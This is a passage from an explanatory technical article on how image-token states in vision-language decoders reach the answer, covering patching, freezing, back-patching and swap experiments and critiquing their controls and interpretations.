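Ghosh and colleagues also found that three measures of image-token geometry stabilize early. Two of them are matrix entropy, which describes how evenly the states spread over different directions, and intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe their local variation. Neither would change if a layer rotated all the image-token states in the same way, but an attention head with fixed matrices would read something quite different after the rotation. Stable geometry alone therefore doesn't make states interchangeable, and the replacement experiment is better evidence that they are.

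### Replacing computations with averages

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, replaced image-token activations with averages instead of earlier states. Their method, Patch-to-Prune, targets the seven matrix multiplications in each decoder layer (four in attention and three in the feed-forward block). For each multiplication, they averaged the output over the image positions of 100 examples. In chosen layers, they then used this average at every image position instead of computing the real output.

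The seven multiplications include the ones that produce keys and values. In a changed layer, every image token therefore has the same value, v̄, and a text position receives

Σ over image tokens j of α(i, j) × v̄ = A × v̄

where A is its total attention to the image. Nothing in v̄ depends on the picture. So this method stops the updates specific to a picture and also prevents text positions from reading the picture in that layer. It is closer to withdrawal than to freezing, although the image tokens keep their earlier content and a later, unchanged layer can still read it.

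The researchers changed layers cumulatively, either from the first layer forwards or from the last layer backwards. On questions about objects, spatial relations and science, the models tolerated the change in many early and late layers but not in the middle ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, the sensitive layers were about 14 to 21. The change also blocks reading from the image tokens, so these results mean that the tasks don't require late layers to update the image tokens or read from them.

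The band does not apply to text reading. Chowdhury and colleagues chose layers for each benchmark by limiting the loss of accuracy on 100 validation examples. With the limit set at 1%, the method saved 36% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's computation on POPE but only 3% on TextVQA, evidently because few layers could be changed without harming text reading.

The small validation set also makes the tolerance unreliable. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, a setting chosen to lose at most 1% lowered the TextVQA score on the full test set from 60.1 to 53.4 (54.3 in another of the paper's tables). A 1% loss from a score near 60 is only 0.6 points, or less than one question in 100. The search also tries many boundaries between changed and unchanged layers, which favours settings that happened to do well on the validation examples.

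On POPE, the same model at the same tolerance used as much computation as the full model, so the search apparently found no layer to change. At a 3% tolerance, the search halved the computation. Whether the late layers look necessary or redundant can therefore depend on one or two validation questions.

Another problem is that the method checks the early and late layers separately, then changes both groups together without checking the combination. If text positions can get the same information from either group, changing one group is harmless, but changing both removes that information. This may explain why Qwen2.5-VL-3B's POPE score fell from 87.5 to 52.6 at a tolerance of 5%.

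Some of the drop in scores may come from activations unlike those the model saw in training, instead of from missing information. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on the 100 examples used for the averages, with the averages in place. LLaVA-1.6-7B's TextVQA score at the 1% setting rose from 54.3 to 59.0. But the training also raised its ScienceQA score above that of the unmodified model, so it may have taught the model something about the benchmarks. Training the unmodified model on the same examples would have helped separate the two explanations.

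### The PaliGemma test

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. They replaced the states in layers 15 to 17 (the last three, counting from 0) with those from layers 2 to 4, either for the image tokens or for the text positions. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal output.

| Model | Layers | Early image states in the last three layers | Early text states in the last three layers |
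|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 18 | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 28 | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 42 | 0.28 | 40.89 |

If the normal model were certain of one token, a divergence of 0.20 would mean the changed model gave that token a probability of e^(−0.20), or 82%. A divergence of 34.23 would mean a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The researchers concluded that image-token states hardly change through the decoder, whereas text states need processing in every layer.

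However, the comparison with text is unfair because the overwritten text positions include the last prompt position, from which the model predicts the answer. The output matrix is then applied to a state that has had little or no processing since layer 4, so the prediction is bound to fail. By contrast, early image states can affect the answer only if text positions attend to them in the two or three layers that remain. A fairer comparison would overwrite every text position except the last.

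The conclusion about image tokens doesn't follow either. The effect of inserting different states is roughly

effect ≈ J × D

where D is the difference between the inserted states and the original ones, and J describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the image tokens at that depth. The effect is small if D is small, which means that the states barely changed between layers. It is also small if J is small, which means that text positions hardly read the image tokens from there on.

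Shanbhag and colleagues' measurements fit the second explanation better. Image-token updates grew steeply in the last few layers. Inserting the early states into the middle layers also gave a larger divergence, 0.89. Under the first explanation, the divergence should have been smaller there, because the middle layers are closer to layers 2 to 4 than the final layers are. The larger effect makes sense if more layers remained to use the inserted states.

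The task may also have been insensitive to the image. If the model answered partly from patterns learned in training, changing its image tokens would have had little effect on its output. The main prompt asked how many objects were in the picture, and the researchers report no run without an image. In a separate question-answering test, suppressing the heads that attended most to image tokens did not lower accuracy from its normal 68%.

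### PaliGemma's different attention mask

PaliGemma's image tokens can attend to the question, unlike those of LLaVA-1.5. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) describe in *PaliGemma* a mask that allows full attention among all image and prompt tokens and is causal only for the answer. They chose it so that the task could affect how image-token states are updated.

A late image token in PaliGemma can therefore contain information about the question, or a partial answer that the model has computed there. Replacing late image-token states with early ones removes both. The small effect suggests that they mattered little for the tested prompt, but it is not evidence about LLaVA-1.5, whose image tokens could not have contained either.

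The mask also explains a result that Shanbhag and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak integration between image and text. In Qwen2-VL-2B, attention from image tokens to text was necessarily zero because the model uses a causal mask and the image came before the text. In PaliGemma-3B, where the mask allows this attention, it was small but not zero.

### Inserting another image's states

A researcher can separate the two explanations for a small effect by inserting the states of a different image. These states should come from the same layer, so that they resemble what the next layer normally receives, and the correct answer should differ between the two images. For example, the model could process an image of a red car up to layer 24 and then receive the image-token states from an image of a blue car. D is then large for color. If "blue" becomes more likely, text positions must be reading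 the image tokens after layer 24.

Together with the insertion of the same image's earlier states, this gives four possible outcomes.

| Same image, earlier states | Different image, same layer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small effect | Large effect | Text positions read the image tokens, but the intervening updates matter little |
| Small effect | Small effect | Text positions hardly use the image tokens from this layer on, so the first test says little about how much the states changed |
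| Large effect | Large effect | Text positions read the image tokens and may need the intervening updates |
| Large effect | Small effect | The earlier states probably disturb the model because they are unfamiliar at this depth |

In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens attend only to the fixed system prompt and to one another. If the researcher replaces the activations of all 576 image tokens after layer 24 with those from the blue-car run, their later states are therefore exactly the same as in a normal run on the blue car. In PaliGemma, the replaced tokens can also attend to prompt positions that already contain information about the red car, so their later states mix information from both images.

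A small effect needs careful interpretation, because the text positions may already encode the answer "red" by layer 24. The change in the score difference between "red" and "blue" is a more sensitive measure than the final answer. A large effect shows that text positions read the inserted tokens, but not that the model needs to read image tokens in those layers during a normal run.

Shanbhag and colleagues report no such control. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separate studies have each run half of the test. Ghosh and colleagues found that inserting earlier states of the same image hardly changed the model's captions. Shi and colleagues changed most of its answers in a word-reading task by swapping in another image's keys and values at layer 22 of 28. Together, these results point to the first row of the table, in which late layers read information that was already there. But Ghosh and colleagues measured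 the general meaning of captions, while Shi and colleagues tested single words, which may depend on updates that a caption does not need. The test requires both insertions at the same layer and on the same questions.

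## Testing whether an attribute shift in image tokens reaches the answer

Suppose a researcher changes the colour of a car in a photograph from red to blue and runs LLaVA-1.5-7B on both versions. The image-token activations differ clearly at layer 28 of 32, but the activations at the text positions look the same. The model may have processed the colour and then not used it, but several other causes can produce the same pattern, and distinguishing them requires further tests.

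### Measuring the shift

Call the red version image A and the blue version image B. The prompt must be the same in both runs, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The relative shift at position i after layer l is

shift(i, l) = ‖h_B(i, l) − h_A(i, l)‖ / ‖h_A(i, l)‖

where h_A and h_B are the states in the two runs. The researcher computes this at every layer, separately for image tokens and text positions.

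The two images need the same dimensions because some models produce more image tokens for larger images. If the measurement continues into the answer, both runs should receive the same answer words. Otherwise, the text positions will differ because the words do. The causal mask prevents the image from affecting text positions before it, such as LLaVA's system prompt, so including them in an average only dilutes the measured shift. Running the red image twice shows how much of the shift is numerical noise.

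In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) overlaid each of 700 street photographs with a sentence such as "Rate this image as 8/10", varied the number, and asked six models to rate the picture's visual appeal. The overlay changed the ratings 2.5 times as much as severely degrading the image did. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that the ratings did not respond equally to all visible changes.

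For five of the models, Shalankin also measured the cosine similarity between the edited and clean activations at each layer, and interpreted values above 0.95 as a sign that text and vision had fused. That interpretation is doubtful because two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.95 still differ by 32% of their length, and that difference could carry information about the edit. In Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, the similarity passed 0.95 by layer 2, but at layer 6 of 43 a simple classifier could still identify which of the six numbers was on the image with 99% accuracy.

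### Why some shift is expected at every depth

The encoder gives the decoder different vectors for the two images. Let D(i, l) be the difference h_B(i, l) − h_A(i, l). Each layer adds its updates to the running state, so

D(i, l) = D(i, 0) + Σ over layers k from 1 to l of [Δa(i, k) + Δf(i, k)]

where Δa and Δf are the differences between the two runs' attention and feed-forward updates. If the decoder updated an image token in exactly the same way in both runs, the sum would be zero, and the encoder's original difference would still be present after layer 32. It would disappear only if the updates cancelled it exactly, and LLaVA's training gives the model no particular reason to do that. A shift at layer 28 is therefore what we should expect even from a decoder that does nothing with the colour.

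Even a layer with random weights would produce different outputs for different inputs, so different updates for different colours aren't evidence that the decoder processed the colour. The colour shift in the image tokens can grow with depth even if no layer does anything specific with colour.

Early layers seem to add little for many tasks. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that image tokens change very little in the shallow layers, and that letting them skip the first six layers left performance on general benchmarks the same or slightly better. Most of the shift at layer 6 was therefore probably already there at layer 0. In PaliGemma-3B, Shanbhag and colleagues found that image tokens stayed very similar from one layer to the next through layer 10 of 18, and the similarity was still about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15.

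The relative shift can also change when the difference does not. Suppose D has length 3 at every layer, while the length of the whole state grows from 10 at layer 0 to 60 at layer 28. The relative shift then falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The researcher should therefore also report the length of D and its cosine similarity to D at layer 0. If the decoder carries D forward unchanged, the length stays constant and the similarity stays at 1.

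Even if the difference in the image tokens changes a lot after layer 0, the researcher needs to compare it with the effect of an unrelated edit. They could change the texture of the pavement, adjusting the edit until it shifts the image tokens at layer 0 as much as repainting the car does. If both edits produce a difference that grows from 3 to 9 by layer 28, the growth is not specific to the car's colour. The pavement edit also provides a baseline for the text positions, which usually shift a little whatever changes in the picture.

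### What follows if no text position changes

The recordings show that the attribute had no effect on an answer if every text position, including those of the generated words, has exactly the same state in both runs at every layer.

The final state at the last prompt position is the same in both runs, so the output matrix assigns the same probabilities to the first answer token. If both runs choose the same token, the next text position starts from the same word vector. By assumption, its states also match at every layer, so the probabilities for the second token are the same too. The same argument applies to each later token until the answer ends, however large the image-token shift is.

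For a one-token answer, a matching final state at the last prompt position is enough. A longer answer requires the full condition, because the fiftieth generated token could still take the colour from the image even if every prompt position matched in both runs.

The proof also gives the researcher a quick way to check the recording. If the model's probabilities for "red" and "blue" differ between the two runs, some text position must have changed, so a recording that shows no change at any text position is incomplete.

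The shift at text positions is almost never exactly zero, because attention gives every accessible image token a positive weight, however small. The researcher has to judge whether the shift is small enough to ignore, and the length of the shift vector alone is a poor basis for that judgment.

To see why, take the model's scores for words before it converts them into probabilities, which are called logits. Let m be the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red". If z is the final state at the last prompt position after normalisation, and w is a word's row in the output matrix, then

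change in m = (w_blue − w_red) · (z_B − z_A)

Suppose z has length 64, the difference between the two rows has length 2, and z shifts by 1%, or 0.64. If the shift points along the difference between the rows, m changes by 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, enough to reverse a close decision. A shift of the same length in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions would typically change m by only about 0.02. These lengths are invented, but the example shows that whether a 1% shift can change the answer depends on its direction.

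The states at text positions can change without affecting the answer. In a one-token test, for example, the state at the question word "car" after layer 32 may differ between the runs, but no later layer uses it, and the model predicts the answer from the last prompt position. Even a change at the last prompt position leaves all the probabilities the same if it raises every word's logit equally. To show that the attribute reached the answer, the researcher has to measure the answer's logits.

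### Simple reasons for an image-only shift

The question may not require the attribute. If the prompt asks how many people are crossing the street, the text positions are unlikely to take in the colour of the car. It is better to ask about the colour directly, preferably with a choice such as "Is the car red or blue?", which makes the answer's logits easy to compare. In LLaVA-1.5, the image-token shift will be identical for both questions because the image comes before the question, so any new difference between the runs must appear at the text positions.

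Averaging can hide a small text-side change. If one text position shifts by 30% and 19 others shift by 1%, the average is 2.45%, which may be hard to distinguish from an unrelated edit that shifts them all by 2%. Signed averages are worse because the changes cancel out if half the pairs change red to blue and the other half blue to red. Plotting each position separately and changing the colour in the same direction in every pair avoids both problems. The researcher can also train a classifier to recognise the colour from the text-side states and test it on new image pairs. The classifier can detect a consistent change too small to stand out in a plot of lengths, but it can't show whether the model uses that change.

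The shift may also occur where no later computation uses it, especially in the last layer, whose updates can be very large. In PaliGemma-3B, Shanbhag and colleagues found that the length of the feed-forward update to the image tokens jumped from about 100 to about 400 in the final layer. An edit could cause its largest shift there without affecting the answer. The same can happen in earlier layers if the text positions have already stopped taking this information from the image tokens.

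### Attributes that take shape too late

An attribute can also become usable in the image tokens too late for the layers that would have read it. Suppose heads in layer 16 of 32 move an object's identity to the text positions, but the image tokens don't contain that identity in a form those heads can use until layer 24. The information is then present in the late layers but never reaches the text positions.

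Back-patching can test for this. The researcher runs the model once and stores the late image-token states, then runs it again on the same image and copies those states into an earlier layer, so that they are available when the heads in layer 16 operate. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used this method on text-only models for two-step questions, such as working out who someone is and then recalling a fact about that person. When the model completes the first step in a late layer, the early layers that hold the needed fact have already run. Copying the late state back to those layers often produced the correct answer.

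In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) applied back-patching to Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They built matching image and text versions of five tasks, such as counting objects in a picture and counting the same words in a list. The models usually did better on the text versions. The image tokens gradually became more similar to the matching text tokens across the layers, but much of this happened after other positions had already taken information from them.

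Back-patching raised accuracy on the image versions by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions. In one of the best settings for Gemma-3-12B, the researchers copied states from around layer 36 of 48 to around layer 5. To check whether any extra processing would help, they also back-patched the text prompts. The text prompts gained less in about 79% of cases, so extra processing probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

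The average overstates the typical gain, though. Pixtral-12B gained 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene, while the other 14 results average about 3.7. On naming an object's colour from its position, the three models gained 0.6, 4.0 and 1.5 points. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the best of several hundred layer combinations for each task and model, which favours combinations that happened to do well. For Qwen2-VL-7B, most of the best source layers were in the middle of the decoder, so its results provide little evidence about attributes that form in the last third.

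Factual questions are a harder case because the model has to recognise the pictured object or person before it can recall anything about them. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models that accept images with their text-only counterparts, or with the same model given the name in text. The comparison included only questions for which the model had correctly identified the picture. Eleven of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from a picture than from a name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly from pictures, while its text-only counterpart answered 30% correctly from names.

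Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA models recognise the object too late to use the early feed-forward layers that help recall facts. They trained classifiers to identify the object at each layer. In three LLaVA-style models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late layers, whereas in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B it was high throughout. But the classifiers used the states at the question positions, so the late rise shows when the object's identity reaches the text. The image tokens may have contained it much earlier.

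For these models, Venhoff and colleagues selected questions that the image model got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. Back-patching, which copies later image-token states to earlier layers, corrected only 13% of them. Inserting the text model's early feed-forward outputs for the object's name corrected 35% when the researchers chose the positions carefully and 16% when they chose them at random.

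A clear gain from back-patching supports the idea that the image information formed too late, but the lack of a gain is only limited evidence against it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the copied states came from layers 6 to 16 of 32, so the test included no late states. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they came from layers 27 to 37 of 40, most of which are late, but the researchers inserted them in layers 13 to 23, which may come after the early layers that recall facts. Back-patching can also fail because an early layer receives states unlike those it normally processes.

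A freezing experiment gives more direct evidence about when image tokens come to encode the identity of a person or object. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) froze the image tokens from an early layer until layer 20 and asked the model to name the subject of the picture. A LLaVA model with a different vision encoder, SigLIP, still recognised almost half of the subjects it had previously recognised when the tokens were frozen from layer 0. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more updates to the tokens, and caught up with the other models only when the freeze began at about layer 13 of 32. The image tokens apparently need a good deal of processing in the decoder before LLaVA-1.5-7B can name some subjects, but most of that processing happens before the last third of the layers.

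Recognizing a subject early didn't narrow the gap between text and picture accuracy in recalling facts. Cohen and colleagues separated subjects that two models could name with image tokens frozen before layer 5 from those that needed later updates. The gap was slightly larger for the early group, at 18.2 points compared with 15.4 in one model and 18.3 compared with 17.0 in the other. It should have been smaller if late recognition were the main cause. Evidently, a subject's identity can be available early in the image tokens without the text positions using it well.

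A model can also name a pictured subject but fail to answer questions about it simply because it doesn't know the facts. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B named the subject for 35% and 47% of the queries on two benchmarks, but answered only 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph. Accuracy was still only 8% and 14% when the question included the subject's name, so the model probably didn't know most of the facts.

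### The swap test

The swap test inserts the blue car's image-token states into the red car's run after each layer l in turn, rather than only after layer 24. It measures how much the image tokens can still change the answer through the layers after l.

Let m again be the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red". The result of the swap is

R(l) = (m_patched(l) − m_original) / (m_second − m_original)

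where m_original comes from the red car, m_second from the blue car, and m_patched(l) from the run with the swap after layer l. Nikankin and colleagues normalise logit differences in a similar way when they measure how much of a model's performance a set of components explains.

At layer 0, R equals 1 because the prompt is the same in both runs, so replacing all the image tokens at the input turns the red run into the blue run. After the last layer, R equals 0 because no later layer can use the replaced states. Both values help check the code. Qwen3-VL adds more image features in the first few layers, so the researcher has to swap those as well for R to equal 1 at layer 0.

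The table shows an invented example for a 32-layer model.

| Swap after layer | Logit difference, blue minus red | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | 1 | blue |
| 12 | +2.5 | 0.9 | blue |
| 20 | −1.0 | 0.2 | red |
| 26 | −1.9 | 0.02 | red |
| 32 | −2.0 | 0 | red |

The original image gives −2.0 and the second image gives +3.0, so the denominator is 5.0. For the swap after layer 12, R is (2.5 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.9, so the image tokens still determine nearly the whole outcome at that point. The swap after layer 20 no longer changes the answer, but it still moves the logits a fifth of the way towards blue, so colour information must still pass from the image tokens to text positions somewhere in layers 21 to 32. The swap after layer 26 has almost no effect. If the image tokens still shift strongly at layer 26, they contain the colour, but it hardly affects the answer from there on.

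An R of 0.2 doesn't mean the model takes 20% of its colour information from later layers, because the newly read "blue" has to compete with any "red" already in the text positions. R can fall below 0 or rise above 1, since mixing two runs may produce effects that neither run produces alone. The researcher should report such values as they are, and compare all results with those from a swap that changes only the pavement.

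The ratio becomes unstable when the two original runs give nearly the same logit difference. If they give −2.0 and −1.9, a patched value of −1.8 yields R = 2, although the swap changed almost nothing. A denominator near zero also means that changing the attribute had almost no effect on this logit difference, so there is little influence to trace. The researcher should report the raw differences for these pairs, compute R only above a minimum denominator chosen in advance, and state how many pairs fall below it. For an average over many pairs, it is safer to orient them all in the same direction and divide the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators, so that a few small denominators can't dominate the result.

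This test changes what text positions read in every layer after l, so it measures all the remaining influence, whereas Shi and colleagues used a single-layer swap.

Cohen and colleagues ran the closest published test, but they used pictures of different subjects instead of changing a single attribute. Their dataset contains celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, and LLaVA-1.5-7B could name 925 of them. They swapped the image-token states at one layer and recorded whether the model named the original subject or the inserted one.

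When the swap was made at layer 14 of 32 or earlier, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the inserted subject, even when the original picture showed a basketball player and the inserted one a company logo. The text positions had access to the original image for 13 layers, but the later information overrode whatever they had taken from it. The model switched to naming the original subject when the swap was made at about layer 20, and swaps after layer 25 no longer changed the answer. In two 32-layer LLaVA models with a newer language model, the switch came at layer 17 with a SigLIP image encoder and at layer 24 with a CLIP encoder.

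These results suggest that most information about a subject's identity moves from the image tokens to text positions before the last third of LLaVA-1.5-7B, though the image tokens still have some influence for a few layers after that. Cohen and colleagues counted names, which can hide small changes in the logits. Swapping whole pictures also replaces every clue about the subject at once, so the layer at which the name stops changing may be a poor estimate of when the model reads a single colour.

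### When the question comes before the image

In LLaVA-1.5, late layers can't adapt the image tokens to the question because the question comes after the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the prompt before the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which both have 28 layers, so that the image tokens could attend to the prompt. Their results are the best evidence that late updates to image tokens can contribute to an answer.

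Most of their images contained two or three simple shapes in different colours, each covering a 4 × 4 block of image tokens. A typical prompt asked which object was to the left of the blue square. The researchers first trained a classifier to predict from an object's image tokens whether the prompt referred to that object. Accuracy started near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the prompt was empty or only described the objects, accuracy stayed near 50% in all layers, so the classifier must have relied on something the question had added to the image tokens.

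Song and colleagues then computed the average difference between an object's activations when the prompt referred to it and when it did not. Adding this difference to another object, or subtracting it from the correct one, changed about 60% of the answers in the counting task and nearly all in the other two. Random vectors of the same length worked less well. The method also worked on 100 photographs, so this signal is not limited to drawings of shapes.

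To study colour and shape, they ran images through the model without any text. The average state of all red objects, minus the average state of all objects, gives a direction for "red", which they scaled to length 1. The dot product of an image token's state with this direction measures how strongly the token represents red. For object o, attribute a and layer l, they compared two questions about the same image:

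amplification(a, l) = projection(o, a, question about o, l) − projection(o, a, question about the other object, l)

The encoder's contribution to the image tokens is the same for both questions, so the subtraction removes it. In the late layers, an object's colour and shape became stronger when the question referred to that object. Colours and shapes that were absent from the image changed much less. The increase began several layers after the classifier could first detect which object the question was about. Song and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mark the relevant object and the later layers strengthen its attributes.

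To test whether the attribute shift affects the answer, the experiment froze the relevant object's image tokens from a chosen layer onward. Freezing lowered the logit gap, which is the logit of that object's colour minus the logit of the other object's colour, at every starting layer tested, including the final layers. Freezing also lowered the gap for shape, but by less when it started later. Freezing only layer 28 should have no effect, so the reductions must depend on updates that later layers still use.

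In a further experiment, the researchers added the direction for a colour or shape to the image tokens at layers 20, 22 and 24. Adding it at the relevant object changed the logit gap much more than adding it at the other object, and the effect was strongest in the late layers. Text positions therefore respond to the attributes in late image tokens. However, the added vectors had lengths of up to 120, so the experiment does not show how much the model responds to the smaller changes that occur in its normal processing.

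The freezing result supports a somewhat less specific conclusion than Song and colleagues draw. Freezing blocks every update to the object's tokens, including updates unrelated to its colour or shape. It also gives later layers image-token states from an earlier layer than the rest of the sequence, which may reduce the gap for unrelated reasons. Removing only the question-dependent increase along the "red" direction would test more specifically whether that increase affects the answer.

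These findings seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, who froze all image tokens after layer 24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B and found almost unchanged benchmark scores. Input order probably explains part of the difference, because when the image comes first, freezing has no question-dependent amplification to remove.

The measures also differ, since a smaller logit gap rarely changes the answer when the model is confident. A benchmark score can therefore stay the same even if the gap shrinks on nearly every question. In the steering experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 99% of the spatial-relation questions correctly, so many of its logit gaps may have been large enough to shrink without changing the answer.

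Song and colleagues measured the amplification of colours and shapes only on synthetic images. Their test on photographs covered only the earlier signal that marks the relevant object. A coloured shape on a plain background may produce a cleaner effect than a car on a crowded street. The two groups also tested different models.

Running the same questions and images in both orders would help separate these explanations. If freezing the late image tokens lowers the logit gap only when the question comes first, the amplification is a likely cause. If it lowers the gap equally in both orders, the drop must come from another change the late layers make to the image tokens, or from the disturbance that freezing causes.
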